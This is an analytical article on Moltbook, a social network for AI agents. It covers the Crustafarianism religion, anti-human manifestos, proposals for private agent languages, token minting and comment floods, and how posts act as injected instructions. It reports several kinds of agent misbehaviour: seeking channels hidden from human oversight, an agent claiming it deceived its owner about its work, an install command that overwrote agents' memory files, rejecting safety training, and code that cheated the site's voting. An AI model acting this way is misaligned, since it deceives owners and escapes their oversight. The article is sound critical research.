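Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of Moltbook posts up to 18 March for messages written to get agents to pass them on, then traced related posts over time. One agent had written most of the posts about the church. Other agents posted about it too, and some continued for a while after the main one slowed down, which didn't happen with any other such campaign in their search.

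The agents that spread the religion had usually been asked to. The post addressed to "the 45" urged them to carry the religion to Discord servers, Slack workspaces and their owners' social networks. It told them to treat any agent asking about memory or purpose as a chance to share the message, and described this as "ministry" rather than marketing. Although many agents responded to the church, fewer than ten posts containing the installation instructions came from agents other than the main one.

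RenBot is the best candidate for an agent that took up the idea without following the church's instructions, since it wrote a new text with its own tenets and rituals. But its owner may have read about Crustafarianism and suggested writing the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the same point about the religion in general. It was famous among humans within a day or two, so people who liked the website may have been responsible for some of its apparent spread between agents.

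Li found that the religion's share of the site's content fell from 0.51 per cent before the outage to 0.18 per cent afterwards. But if one agent wrote most of the posts, the share depended heavily on how soon its owner reconnected it and how often it then posted. In that case, we can't learn much from the fall about how the religion spread or what the other agents would have done.

The second measurement comes from topic models, programs that group posts by similar wording. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran one on posts from the first twelve days and found a distinct group with the keywords "sacred", "church" and "covenant", which they identify as Crustafarianism. This confirms that Moltbook had a recognisable body of religious writing, but it doesn't show how many agents wrote it or whether they were responding to one another. Brach and colleagues think that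 much of what looked like culture on Moltbook was weakly connected posts in a common style.

### Whether it changed what agents did

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the command to install Crustafarianism overwrote an agent's personality file and memory with versions containing the church's gospel. The agent would then read the gospel every time it woke up, instead of what its owner had written.

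The command would replace an agent's files even if the agent had no interest in the religion and ran it only to see what it did. Because software made the change, it is poor evidence that one agent can convert another by argument. Nobody has established how many agents ran the command, or how many owners noticed and restored the old files.

It is harder to tell whether converts behaved differently away from the forum. Several tenets praise things that agents did anyway. An agent that regards its heartbeat as prayer still wakes on the same timer, and one that holds memory sacred still saves notes before a session ends. Rebuilding an index every week because of the Book of Molt would be a change in behavior, but forum posts can't show whether any agent did it.

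The religion led to at least one piece of working software, jongartmann's *crustafarian*. This module turns the five tenets, which were already close to engineering advice, into tools for keeping an agent's identity and memory intact between sessions. It includes a log that the agent can add to but not erase, and regular checkpoints tied to the heartbeat.

By about 2 February, the church's website carried a banner for an official crypto token, so somebody had a financial reason to keep the story going.

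### Other beliefs on the site

Zhang and colleagues counted 50 submolts related to religion, with Crustafarianism the most prominent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of Moltbook's social network, found several groups of posts in religious language. One had the keywords "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". Another combined "church" and "covenant" with "robotheism" (the belief that AI is a god) and "corrigibility" (an AI safety term for a system's willingness to accept correction).

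The study treats all of this as Crustafarianism, but none of these keywords relates to lobsters or molting, and they may well belong to separate inventions. The group that Brach and colleagues found could have the same problem, since two of its three keywords also appear in the robotheism group. Estimates of Crustafarianism's size that rely on general religious vocabulary are therefore probably too high.

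Established religions appeared as well. Alexander described an agent whose Indonesian owner used it to remind the family to pray five times a day. On Moltbook, it offered an Islamic perspective on another agent's post about moving to a different language model. When an agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, the same agent replied that Islamic jurisprudence would probably recognise the relationship. Alexander saw no evidence that the agent had a religion, but thought its work had put it in an Islamic frame of mind.

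Lewis found agents borrowing from Islamic scholarship. Scholars judge hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, partly by the chain of people who passed them on. Some agents proposed similar chains for checking where a skill or memory came from before trusting it. Lewis argues that agents tend to use human traditions as metaphors for engineering principles rather than as beliefs to follow. Much of Crustafarianism also fits that description.

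### Earlier religions from language models

Models had produced religious text before Moltbook. In 2024, the developer Andy Ayrey set up long conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and the copies produced a mock gospel about an obscene internet meme. Ayrey then trained another model, Truth Terminal, partly on such material and gave it an account on X, where it posted about the gospel to a growing audience. That October, someone launched a crypto token based on the joke, and Truth Terminal promoted it.

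Anthropic reported that conversations between later Claude models could spiral into talk of cosmic bliss, even without a meme to start them. The company also had one AI supervise another that was running a vending machine, and staff sometimes found that the two had spent the night chatting about "eternal transcendence". Alexander also mentions Spiralism, a loose set of mystical ideas that OpenAI's GPT-4o converged on as human users carried messages between chatbots.

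These cases make it more believable that rk's agent turned to religion without rk suggesting it. But models in open-ended conversation mostly produced vague talk of unity and transcendence, while the Church of Molt started with a website, a recruitment target and an installation command. That looks more like a project that an agent or its owner set out to launch.

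## Manifestos against humans and proposals for private languages

Around the same time as Crustafarianism, a few Moltbook posts about getting rid of humans or escaping their attention caused a much bigger stir. The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", and Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Most people knew these posts only from screenshots on X, several of which turned out to be misleading.

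### The "Total Purge" manifesto

One of the top posts on 31 January was "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an agent called Evil. The manifesto's four articles run from "The Human Plague" to "The World of Steel". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quoted the lines "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed". Evil also called humanity a "biological error that must be corrected by fire". The investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and found it "terrifying", according to Futurism.

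The Express Tribune reported tens of thousands of votes for Evil's post, and We Got This Covered, citing The Sun, reported more than 111,380. Neither figure shows how many agents liked the post. Dube and colleagues found only about 12,000 active agents in the largest submolts on the site's busiest day. Another top post from that weekend had 316,416 upvotes, and Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the post's owner must have found a way to create unlimited votes. Someone may have inflated the votes for Evil's post in the same way.

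The manifesto drew little discussion, although posts from Moltbook's first ten days averaged about 32 comments. One of the agents that replied mocked it as edgy.

Nobody has established who wrote the manifesto. It appeared before Moltbook secured its open database, so an outsider could have posted it under Evil's name. If the agent did write it, the name suggests that somebody had cast it as a villain. A person was certainly behind at least one hostile post. The Daily Dot described screenshots in which an X user showed how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

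Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably include a manifesto for destroying all humans, because the models were trained on so much apocalyptic science fiction. This explanation is compatible with human prompting. An owner can supply the idea by writing "you are evil" in a personality file, and the model can add details such as the plague, the cage and the world of steel.

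Li dates the first anti-human post to 01:01 UTC on 30 January. Its author's timing score was 0.881, in the range that Li treats as ambiguous. An unprompted agent that posts at 22 per cent of its heartbeats would get the same score, so the timing doesn't show whether a human prompted the post.

### Requests for private channels

*No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes three other viral posts asking for ways to communicate out of human sight. One asked whether agents should create a language that only they could understand, another asked "Why do we communicate in English at all?", and a third argued that agents "need private spaces".

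Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots on this subject. In a post on X quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, he reported that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist. According to Brown, the suggestion that agents create their own language came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs.

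Stewart's finding is good evidence about those three screenshots, which did a lot to spread the story. It is weaker evidence about private-channel posts in general, because people chose these three to share, and an advertisement is more likely than an ordinary post to be written for sharing. It also doesn't show who worded the three posts, since a marketer's agent may well write its own advertisements.

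Platformer lists two other famous screenshots as fakes. In one, an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. The other was about a test that only a bot could pass, by clicking a button 10,000 times in a second. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but the screenshots he was quoting also turned out to be fake.

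An agent called Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known accounts on the site, was the most persistent campaigner for private channels. It called for encrypted messaging between agents, secure against "humans watching the feed", but denied wanting secrecy. Alexander found that its owner had created the messaging app it preferred. He interpreted the campaign as excessive loyalty rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control.

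That reading seems right to the extent that the campaign served the owner's interests, but this could have happened without the owner dictating anything. An agent that works on a messaging app every day has the app in its memory files and will tend to mention it.

Agents also had a practical reason to request encryption, because the open database had exposed Moltbook's existing private messages. Encryption would hide their messages from the site and from onlookers, but not normally from owners, who can read their agents' files.

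### Whether any new language caught on

The fear of a secret AI language goes back to a Facebook experiment from 2017. Researchers trained bots to negotiate with each other over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted from English into a shorthand. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm (Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

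The Facebook bots learned their shorthand through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behavior leads to success. If a shorter phrase still won the hats, the bots became more likely to use it again. The models on Moltbook are already trained, and nothing that happens on the forum changes them. Kahn concludes that they ask for private channels because a bot on a forum for bots is likely to write such a request. Their training data contains science fiction, many Reddit posts asking to talk privately, and probably the news coverage of the 2017 experiment. Dhruv Batra, who worked on that experiment, called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

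Kahn understates how much reinforcement learning goes into current models. Developers use it heavily to teach coding and tool use. But his main point holds, because that training ends before an owner connects the model to Moltbook. A new language could still spread there, but only as a written description that agents read, save to their memory files and follow.

Many agents wrote such descriptions. In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), Beltoft, Brach and colleagues identified 518 posts about new languages in a collection from the first twelve days and classed 59 of them as attempts to evade oversight. They could not determine how far the agents had devised the languages on their own. There is no evidence so far that a group of agents adopted any of these languages.

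Ordinary posts also show little sign of a private language. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 122,438 early posts by language and classified 88.8 per cent as English and 4.2 per cent as Chinese, with small shares for French, Korean and others. This is only a rough check, because the software has to pick from a list of human languages and would probably count a code made of English words as English.

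*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) offers more indirect evidence from 3.1 million posts up to 6 May. It attributes the distinct language of Moltbook's communities to the kinds of agents they attract rather than to agents adapting after they arrive. If agents rarely pick up even the local style of a submolt, they are unlikely to take up an invented language.

Talk about secret languages outlasted most viral topics. Li found that its share fell from 0.75 per cent before the outage to 0.48 per cent afterwards, the smallest drop of the six topics in the study. Li suggests that agents may have kept the subject going themselves. But people selling messaging apps also had a good reason to reconnect their agents quickly, and promotional posts became more common after the restart.

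### Strikes, unions and rights

An agent called DialecticalBot tried to start a Marxist movement on Moltbook, and other agents began to discuss whether they could strike. Refusing to work for an owner seemed impractical, so ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike against the companies that rent out the models. Agents would "switch to open-source models for 24 hours", provisionally on 1 March. When Alexander wrote about the plan, two other agents had offered to join, and Eudaemon_0 was following it without signing up.

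Most agents in these discussions were reluctant to see themselves as workers. One, NullPointerFriend, wrote a post called "Against The Labor Frame".

Alexander doubted that agents that could manage only about four hours of work at a time could organise a strike a month ahead. This obstacle seems smaller than he suggests, because an agent can write the date in its memory file or add the strike to the list of tasks it checks at each heartbeat. Switching models would be harder, because the agent would need permission to change its own settings and access to another model.

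Nobody has reported that the strike took place. The fall in posting around that date isn't evidence of it, because the strikers would have kept working with a different model.

Some posts about rights were angrier. In one, an agent declared that it was no longer a tool and called its safety training "artificial muzzles". One reply offered solidarity from the CAP Union (Collective of Autonomous Processors), which demanded "the Right to Idle and Token Parity". Another ended with "Break the chains." Other political projects were milder. One Claude-based agent founded the Claw Republic as the "first government & society of molts". Alexander said he had done exactly the same when he first discovered social media.

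### How common hostile posts were

Li found anti-human content in 0.43 per cent of posts before the outage and 0.06 per cent afterwards. This 7.2-fold drop was the largest of the six topics, and Li takes it as the strongest sign that people had been driving the subject. There are reasons to doubt this inference, including the change in the mix of posts after the restart (see previous sections).

The numbers are also small enough for one campaign to shift them. If 0.06 per cent of the 226,938 posts in Li's data were hostile, that would be about 136 posts. The same data include 118 identical "Karma for Karma" posts containing the slogan "No more humans", and Li doesn't report whether the keyword search counted them.

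Li found that 97.1 per cent of anti-human content was in top-level posts rather than replies. Li calls this "broadcast injection", meaning that somebody put the material on the site and it didn't spread through conversation. But the average for all six topics was 91 per cent, so anti-human content was only somewhat more concentrated in top-level posts than average. Still, agents seem to have seldom answered a manifesto with more anti-human content.

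Brach and colleagues used two programs to measure the tone of posts from the first twelve days. The first rated 66.6 per cent of posts as neutral, 19.5 per cent as positive and 13.9 per cent as negative. The second identified the main emotion in each post, which was anger in only 63 posts (0.03 per cent), fear in 258 and curiosity in 10.4 per cent. Li and colleagues also found a mostly neutral tone, with positive posts concentrated in greetings and offers of help.

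Brach and colleagues suggest that the calm may come from developers training the models to avoid hostile language. If so, a furious manifesto is more likely than an average post to have come from an unusual prompt. But a post that calmly argues that humans are obsolete can easily be counted as neutral, so the 63 angry posts may not be the only hostile ones.

### How agents generalise about humans

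A study of stereotypes, *How Agents Represent Humans* by Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), comes closer to measuring what agents wrote about people. The researchers searched an archive of about 1.08 million posts by Moltbook agents up to early April for sentences phrased as generalisations about humans, such as "humans are" followed by a quality, or a question about why humans always do something. After removing crypto posts and link-filled advertising, they had 17,343 sentences from 14,729 posts, or 1.4 per cent of all posts.

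OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then read each sentence in context and decided whether it really made a general claim about humans. It found 10,943 that did. Slightly more than half of these described people without judging their competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, and 85 per cent of that group were neutral. The other 5,248 did make such a judgement:

| Quality judged | Share of the 5,248 sentences | Negative, of those | Neutral, of those | Positive, of those |
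|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 49% | 19% | 32% |

Overall, 73 per cent of these judgements were negative. Agents' judgements of humans as a group were mostly unflattering and usually about ability. The typical complaint was that people are slow, forgetful or unable to check work at a machine's speed. The negative share of all the generalisations, including the descriptive ones, stayed at roughly 40 to 46 per cent throughout the period, so the negativity was not limited to the first week.

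Three students who had never read Moltbook labelled 280 of the sentences as a check. GPT-5.1's labels matched the students' majority 90 per cent of the time on whether a sentence was a generalisation and 76 per cent on which quality it concerned. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but many of the sentences labelled "negative" are harmless. One example is "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory", a psychological observation that people forget where they learned things.

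The study also does not compare these generalisations with what agents wrote about other agents, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Moltbook agents complained constantly about their own bad memories, so they might fare no better in the same test. The generalisations were also as concentrated as if 251 agents had each written an equal share, while the archive includes more than 100,000 agents. Xu and colleagues regard this as a broad base of authors because no single agent wrote more than 2.9 per cent, but it is still a small minority of the site's agents.

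Xu and colleagues separately searched for openly hostile posts and found a small set. Some called for humans to disappear or submit, while others described human review as a bottleneck or a security hole. Replying to one of the posts about human review, a trading bot agreed that its clock speed "does not wait for anyone". The researchers deliberately picked out supportive comments, so their examples show that hostile posts could attract support but not how often.

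Researchers tried to measure the spread of hostile language by tracking insults such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that contained such an insult and received comments, 11 had a comment that also used one. Five of those commenters had never used one before. This is slight evidence that contempt was spreading, because repeating a word from a post is normal in conversation, and a comment may repeat an insult to object to it.

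### What a hostile post shows about an agent's aims

Language models write what fits the situation, and fiction has often depicted AIs talking among themselves while humans watch. The journalist Max Read described Moltbook as "a sort of collectively authored auto-written science fiction story". Some of the hostile posts fit a recognisable genre, such as a call to "Subjugate Humanity" that mentions muskets, a bugle and tattered gray lines under a bayonet charge, as though a soldier in the American Civil War had written it.

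Bots had also played rebels before Moltbook existed. In Act I, a 2024 project by the pseudonymous researcher janus, people and bots talked in a shared space. Platformer reports that the bots once attempted a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence.

All of this makes a manifesto weak evidence that an agent wants to harm anyone, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Alexander points out that a chatbot can be seen as playing a helpful assistant, yet a user who asks it for a recipe still gets a real one. Similarly, an agent with access to its owner's files could do real damage while playing a rebel. Stewart, who debunked the screenshots, also told Fortune that AI companies are progressing quickly towards very powerful autonomous agents.

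Alexander suggests asking whether a post has real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about a tedious crypto project, for example, one would check whether the project exists and whether the agent avoids such work when it next has a choice. Many posts lack real causes. One agent thanked another for a new workflow that had ended "weeks" of debate over software design, although agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks and don't deliberate for that long. Brown quotes an owner who found that his agent had described a conversation with him that never happened.

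To show that these posts affected what agents did, somebody would have to find an agent that acted because of something it had written or read. Evidence of a strike would be agents changing models on 1 March. Evidence of a private language would be agents using it to exchange information that they then acted on. For the manifesto, an agent would have to refuse or sabotage its owner's work, with a clear link to the post. Nobody has reported such a case arising from these posts.

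One agent claimed that it ran its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner entered the room, so that the owner would think it was working hard. It wrote that it was actually composing jokes for Moltbook or tidying its memory file. Several agents replied with their own tricks, such as pausing before an answer to make it seem more considered. If the story is true, the agent was deceiving its owner in a small way, which matters more than a manifesto's threat that nobody carries out. But it may equally be another invented anecdote. The owner could find out by checking what controls the fan.

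## Tokens, scams and comment flooding

In Moltbook's first two months, 62.8 per cent of posts were short pieces of code that claimed or launched crypto tokens, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. Religion and talk of revolt were a small part of the site. Other accounts advertised their owners' products, and on 5 February a few of them flooded new posts with automated comments.

Moltbook suited promoters because one person could run any number of accounts for free, and some of the agents reading the posts could spend money. A secret key controls a crypto wallet, and software can use that key without a bank or a person approving each payment. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* mentions an agent with its own wallet, which Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation set up.

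The Tom's Guide article *From praising us to planning our downfall* describes a bot that kept advertising its owner's "20-plus years in professional services leadership", presumably to reach potential clients among the humans reading the site.

### The MOLT token

MOLT is a memecoin, a crypto token with no business behind it, so its price depends on attention. It appeared on Base, a network run by the crypto exchange Coinbase, alongside Moltbook. On 30 January, CoinDesk's *A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (2026) reported that MOLT had risen by more than 7,000 per cent. Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported a rise of more than 1,800 per cent in 24 hours, helped by the investor Marc Andreessen following Moltbook's account on X. The two figures are probably calculated from different starting prices.

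MOLT's market value peaked at $93 million. Within days it had fallen 72 per cent, to $25.7 million on 3 February, according to The Defiant. A later, undated price page, Zerion's *Moltbook (MOLT)*, puts it at $1.41 million, more than 98 per cent below the peak.

Late buyers therefore lost money, but their total losses are unknown. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and most holders never paid the peak price. Trading volume passed $100 million in the first 24 hours, but that figure counts a token again each time someone resells it.

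It's also unclear who launched MOLT. Neither The Defiant nor DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could confirm a link to Moltbook's team. CoinDesk reported that someone created the token through BankrBot, an AI program for crypto trading, and that Moltbook's X account then appeared to claim the trading fees. If so, the people behind the site earned money from MOLT whether or not they launched it.

The best-documented promotion of MOLT came from people on X, not from agents on Moltbook. Besides Andreessen, DL News names the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun and Base's official account.

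### Tokens launched by agents and for them

MOLT was one of thousands of tokens. On 2 February, people and bots created a record 21,870 tokens on Clanker, a token-launching service on Base. The next day, Clanker's three most traded tokens all referred to OpenClaw or Moltbook.

One of these, CLAWD, was named after Griffith's agent. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had launched it. The agent still received all the trading fees, because the person who launched the token had directed them to it.

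Another was the token of Clawnch, a service that let agents launch tokens of their own. An agent wrote a short command in a Moltbook post, and Clawnch created the token and gave the agent a share of the trading fees. The Defiant reported that by 3 February, Clawnch had launched more than 8,600 tokens and agents had earned over $1.3 million in fees.

The fees averaged about $150 per token, although a few popular tokens probably brought in most of the money. Traders paid the fees, so an agent's owner could make money even if the token's price later collapsed. The figures don't show how many agents launched a token on their own initiative, because an owner could tell an agent to post the command or use a script to send it.

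### Posts that mint tokens

Most of the token posts on Moltbook used a protocol called MBC-20, which outside developers had adapted from one for Bitcoin. To "mint" tokens, an account posts a line of code that names the protocol, the operation, the token and an amount, such as 100 CLAW. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens to the account. Owners who link a wallet can later claim them as ordinary crypto tokens on the Base blockchain.

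Minting posts filled the feed because each one cost nothing and earned tokens whether or not anyone read it. Moltbook's rules allowed one post every 30 minutes, so the obvious way to mint faster was to add accounts. Each token also had a limited supply, which gave people a reason to hurry.

Minting peaked on 9 February. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counted 371,221 posts that day, 96 per cent of them for token operations, and 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. Over two months, the study found 109,959 accounts that posted only token operations, 56,417 that posted only ordinary text, and 6,362 that posted both. Of the token posts, 8.2 per cent received a comment, compared with 61.3 per cent of other posts.

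A script can mint tokens without a language model by publishing the same line on a timer. Li's timing method classed 64 per cent of one group of 156 "CLAW Mint" posts as the work of autonomous agents, but such a script would produce the same result.

Li also reported that crypto content became 2.48 times less common after the outage, just as minting began to grow rapidly. But Li searched for terms such as "crypto" and "$CLAW", and minting posts contain "CLAW" without the dollar sign, so the search probably missed most of them.

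Zhang and colleagues call minting the clearest case of financial manipulation on the site. They found one minting text posted 2,411 times under 136 account names and treat this as a coordinated operation. But the protocol requires a fixed formula, so unconnected people would also post identical text. The account names are better evidence of coordination, because a single owner probably registered most or all of the 141 numbered names in the coalition_node_ series.

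### The comment flood of 5 February

The four accounts responsible for most of the flood were EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Li found that they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected from Moltbook's first days, or 32.4 per cent. Of their comments with a usable date, 99.8 per cent were from 5 February.

| Account | Comments counted by Li | Share of Li's sample | Comments counted by Zhang and colleagues |
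|---|---|---|---|
| EnronEnjoyer | 46,074 | 11.4% | 26,018 |
| WinWard | 40,219 | 9.9% | 31,740 |
| MilkMan | 30,970 | 7.6% | 19,134 |
| SlimeZone | 14,136 | 3.5% | 19,975 |
| All four | 131,399 | 32.4% | 96,867 |

The four accounts wrote 28 per cent of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data, so both samples show a flood of similar size. Each sample has comments that the other lacks, so neither is complete. Li's abstract gives the accounts' share as 32 per cent of all comments, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone. The accounts' share of comments across the whole site may have been much smaller.

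The accounts concentrated on new posts. At least 97 per cent of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, and they commented an average of 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. Li thinks the aim was for their comments to be seen first. Nobody has established what the operator hoped to gain from that.

Li argues that one person controlled all four accounts, mainly because of their timing. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between accounts. The accounts took 12 minutes on average to reach a post, so separate scripts watching the same feed would more likely have commented minutes apart, though they could have commented close together by chance. One program using several accounts to work through a list of posts explains the short gaps better.

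Three of the accounts also wrote high-scoring posts on a similar theme. In Zhang and colleagues' data, SlimeZone's "Awakening to Autonomy" scored 730,708, EnronEnjoyer's "Awakening Code" scored 719,000, and a post by MilkMan with a Chinese title meaning "Path to Autonomy" scored 585,886. Fewer than 200,000 agents have ever posted or commented on Moltbook, so these scores are almost certainly fake. The shared theme and inflated scores make it more likely that the accounts had the same operator, although other people could fake votes too.

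The evidence against a single operator is that the comments varied so much. Li measured how similar in meaning pairs of comments from the same account were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.157 for these accounts and 0.258 for ordinary ones. Such variety would be surprising if one operator had used a few fixed templates, but a script that used a language model to answer each post would produce varied comments because the posts vary.

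Comments from different accounts in the group were also about as similar to each other as comments from the same account, with an average similarity of 0.160. Four people writing their own prompts would probably have produced four distinct styles. A single operator therefore seems most likely, though a small group sharing one script would produce the same evidence.

After 5 February, the four accounts' share of the comments in Li's data fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent. Li attributes the fall to a "platform intervention" in the abstract but never describes it in the paper. At that point, Li also began giving priority to posts with at least 20 comments when collecting data. Since the four accounts had preferred posts with little attention, the new sample may have missed some of their later activity.

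Other fast accounts soon did the same on a smaller scale. FiverrClawOfficial posted 6,705 comments, typically three seconds apart. ClaudeOpenBot posted 8,337 in about ten hours on 5 February, while the four accounts were still active. A further 174,282 comments in Li's data have no author name. Li suspects automated commenting by the site or an attempt to hide the source, but deleted accounts or a fault in the data collection could also explain the missing names.

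Some flooding was much cruder. Zhang and colleagues found one comment, associated with an account called botcrong, repeated 10,637 times.

### Advertising and vote trading

The share of strongly promotional posts rose from 20.1 to 28.0 per cent after the outage. Li attributes this to people with something to sell reconnecting their agents fastest. This is plausible, but casual posts fell sharply at the same time, which would raise the promotional share even if the amount of advertising stayed the same.

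The level of promotion is less certain than its rise. Elsewhere, Li classes 52.5 per cent of posts as promotional, leaving out only the few that followed the skill file's suggestions. That figure may be higher because it includes mild self-promotion, or because it covers the full fourteen days and therefore part of the minting wave.

Some advertising looked like news about AI, such as the posts about private channels that Harlan Stewart linked to people marketing messaging apps. Field (2026) repeats that finding in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, an article for The Verge. The article also describes how the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into posting a Moltbook verification phrase on X, which gave him a verified Moltbook account called Grok-1. A marketer could have used the same trick to advertise under a well-known name.

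Andrej Karpathy, who had praised the site days earlier, complained of fake posts "designed to convert attention into ad revenue sharing". X pays some users based on how much attention their posts get, so a user could earn money from a striking screenshot even if it advertised nothing.

Accounts on Moltbook competed for karma. The 118 "Karma for Karma" posts in Li's data appear to offer to trade upvotes. Moltbook's own instructions told agents to upvote generously, so many would probably have agreed readily. One agent, whose post Dube and colleagues reproduce, called the site a "reward-function arcade" and said the way to win was to be loud instead of useful.

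An agent called CircuitDreamer posted code that cheated the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The code exploited a race condition, a flaw in how a program handles simultaneous requests. For example, if the site checks whether an account has already voted and only then records the new vote, many simultaneous votes can all pass the check. Zhang and colleagues point out that the post was both a bug report and a set of instructions for any agent that read it.

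### Who lost money

*When Agents Talk* found more than 3,000 malicious posts among 228,684, or a little over 1 per cent. The largest group advertised a fake source of automated trading signals and came from two accounts. Another group consisted of crypto scam links from 112 accounts, which posted about one link each. Banning two accounts would have stopped the first campaign but barely affected the second.

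Scammers who target humans have to persuade somebody to buy a token or follow a link, but those who target agents can try to make the program run a command or hand over its keys without its owner seeing the post. The same link may work for both kinds of scam if an agent with a wallet can act on it.

Figures exist only for the losses of people who bought MOLT near its peak, and a collapsing memecoin isn't necessarily a scam. No buyer or agent is known to have lost money to a particular scam post on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked a small random sample of crypto transactions mentioned on the site and found that several happened well before the posts that mentioned them. They take this as a sign that the posts had little influence on real trading, but a sample of transactions that agents chose to mention would miss most thefts.

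Theft from OpenClaw users is better documented outside Moltbook. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. These skills installed software that collected passwords, API keys and wallet data. The study gives no figure for the money lost.

Agents could also put their owners' money at risk without any scam. Brach and colleagues detected API keys, passwords and wallet seed phrases in public posts. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores a wallet, so anyone who copies a genuine one can take everything in the wallet. The researchers used automated detection, and some of the phrases may have been invented or belonged to empty wallets.

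### Moltbook's measures against spam

Many accounts exceeded the limit of one post every 30 minutes. The busiest account in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* published 10,235 posts over the 61 days the paper covers, when the limit would have allowed at most 2,928. Brach and colleagues found 14,122 accounts that posted at a rate of more than ten an hour during the first twelve days.

Moltbook also deleted spam. Chen and colleagues counted 57,093 deletions, far fewer than the 356,484 token posts from 9 February alone. They could see only part of the site, so the true number of deletions may be much larger. But Moltbook's counter still showed 2.36 million posts at the end of March. Unless it included deleted posts, most of the minting posts were still there.

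The reverse CAPTCHA that Moltbook added in February was easy to get around, since a script could pass the puzzle to a language model.

Votes may have pushed some crypto posts down the rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that posts with crypto keywords scored an average of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for the rest. However, their keywords included "MOLT", which matches the site's name, so many of the "crypto" posts had nothing to do with crypto. The four highest-scoring posts, all probably fake, could also account for nearly half of the other group's average.

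Minting declined, and by March Moltbook was receiving about as many ordinary posts as token posts each day. Most of the decline came in mid-February, around when the puzzle appeared, so the puzzle may have stopped some of the simplest scripts. Deletions may also have discouraged some people, and popular tokens may have run out. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* suggests that owners may also have given their agents something else to do once minting became less rewarding.

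## Instructions that agents passed to one another

Some posts on Moltbook contain instructions for the agents that read them, such as to give an upvote, make a crypto payment or change their own files. Because these agents can also post, observers worried early on that an instruction could spread by getting every agent that obeyed it to pass it on. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus had warned of "chatbot transmitted disease". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes a cascade in which one injected instruction spreads through the whole network.

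Nobody has documented such a cascade on Moltbook. Researchers have made instructions spread between agents in laboratories since 2024, and people clearly tried to do the same on Moltbook. It is much less clear how many agents obeyed anything they read there.

### Why a post can work as an order

An agent reads a stranger's post in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions. OpenClaw labels parts of that text by origin, but the labels can mislead the model. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested prompt injection on OpenClaw and found that OpenClaw labels group chat messages as coming from the user, even when a stranger wrote them. Moltbook posts should be safer in this respect, because an agent fetches them with a tool and OpenClaw labels them as tool results.

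Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* that the 24 January version of OpenClaw ran heartbeat visits in the same session as the owner's chat. Dube and colleagues describe the session's content as disappearing after each visit, but in this version it could stay until a reset, for example at the end of the day. So a post the agent read at noon could influence its answer to its owner at three. The owner usually had no way of noticing, because the chat window didn't show the visit and OpenClaw hid the agent's reply if the agent had nothing to report.

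A successful injection can do a lot of damage because owners give their agents so much access. Permiso Security's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* lists email, Slack and calendars among the accounts that people connect, and notes that the passwords and keys for these accounts are typically stored in plain text files. The injection can also keep affecting an agent after it leaves the site if the agent copies the instruction into its memory or personality file.

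Moltbook itself can instruct agents more directly, through the heartbeat file that they regularly download and follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posting fell after the site reworded this file, which is probably the best evidence that large numbers of agents there follow written instructions. Permiso Security also found an account that tried to make agents fetch a skill file from a different server. An agent that kept returning to that server would be following the attacker's instructions.

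### How many posts contained instructions

The most widely quoted count comes from *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory. They collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found text meant to manipulate other agents in 506 of them, or 2.6 per cent. Other studies give very different figures, mainly because they count different things.

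| Source | Sample | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
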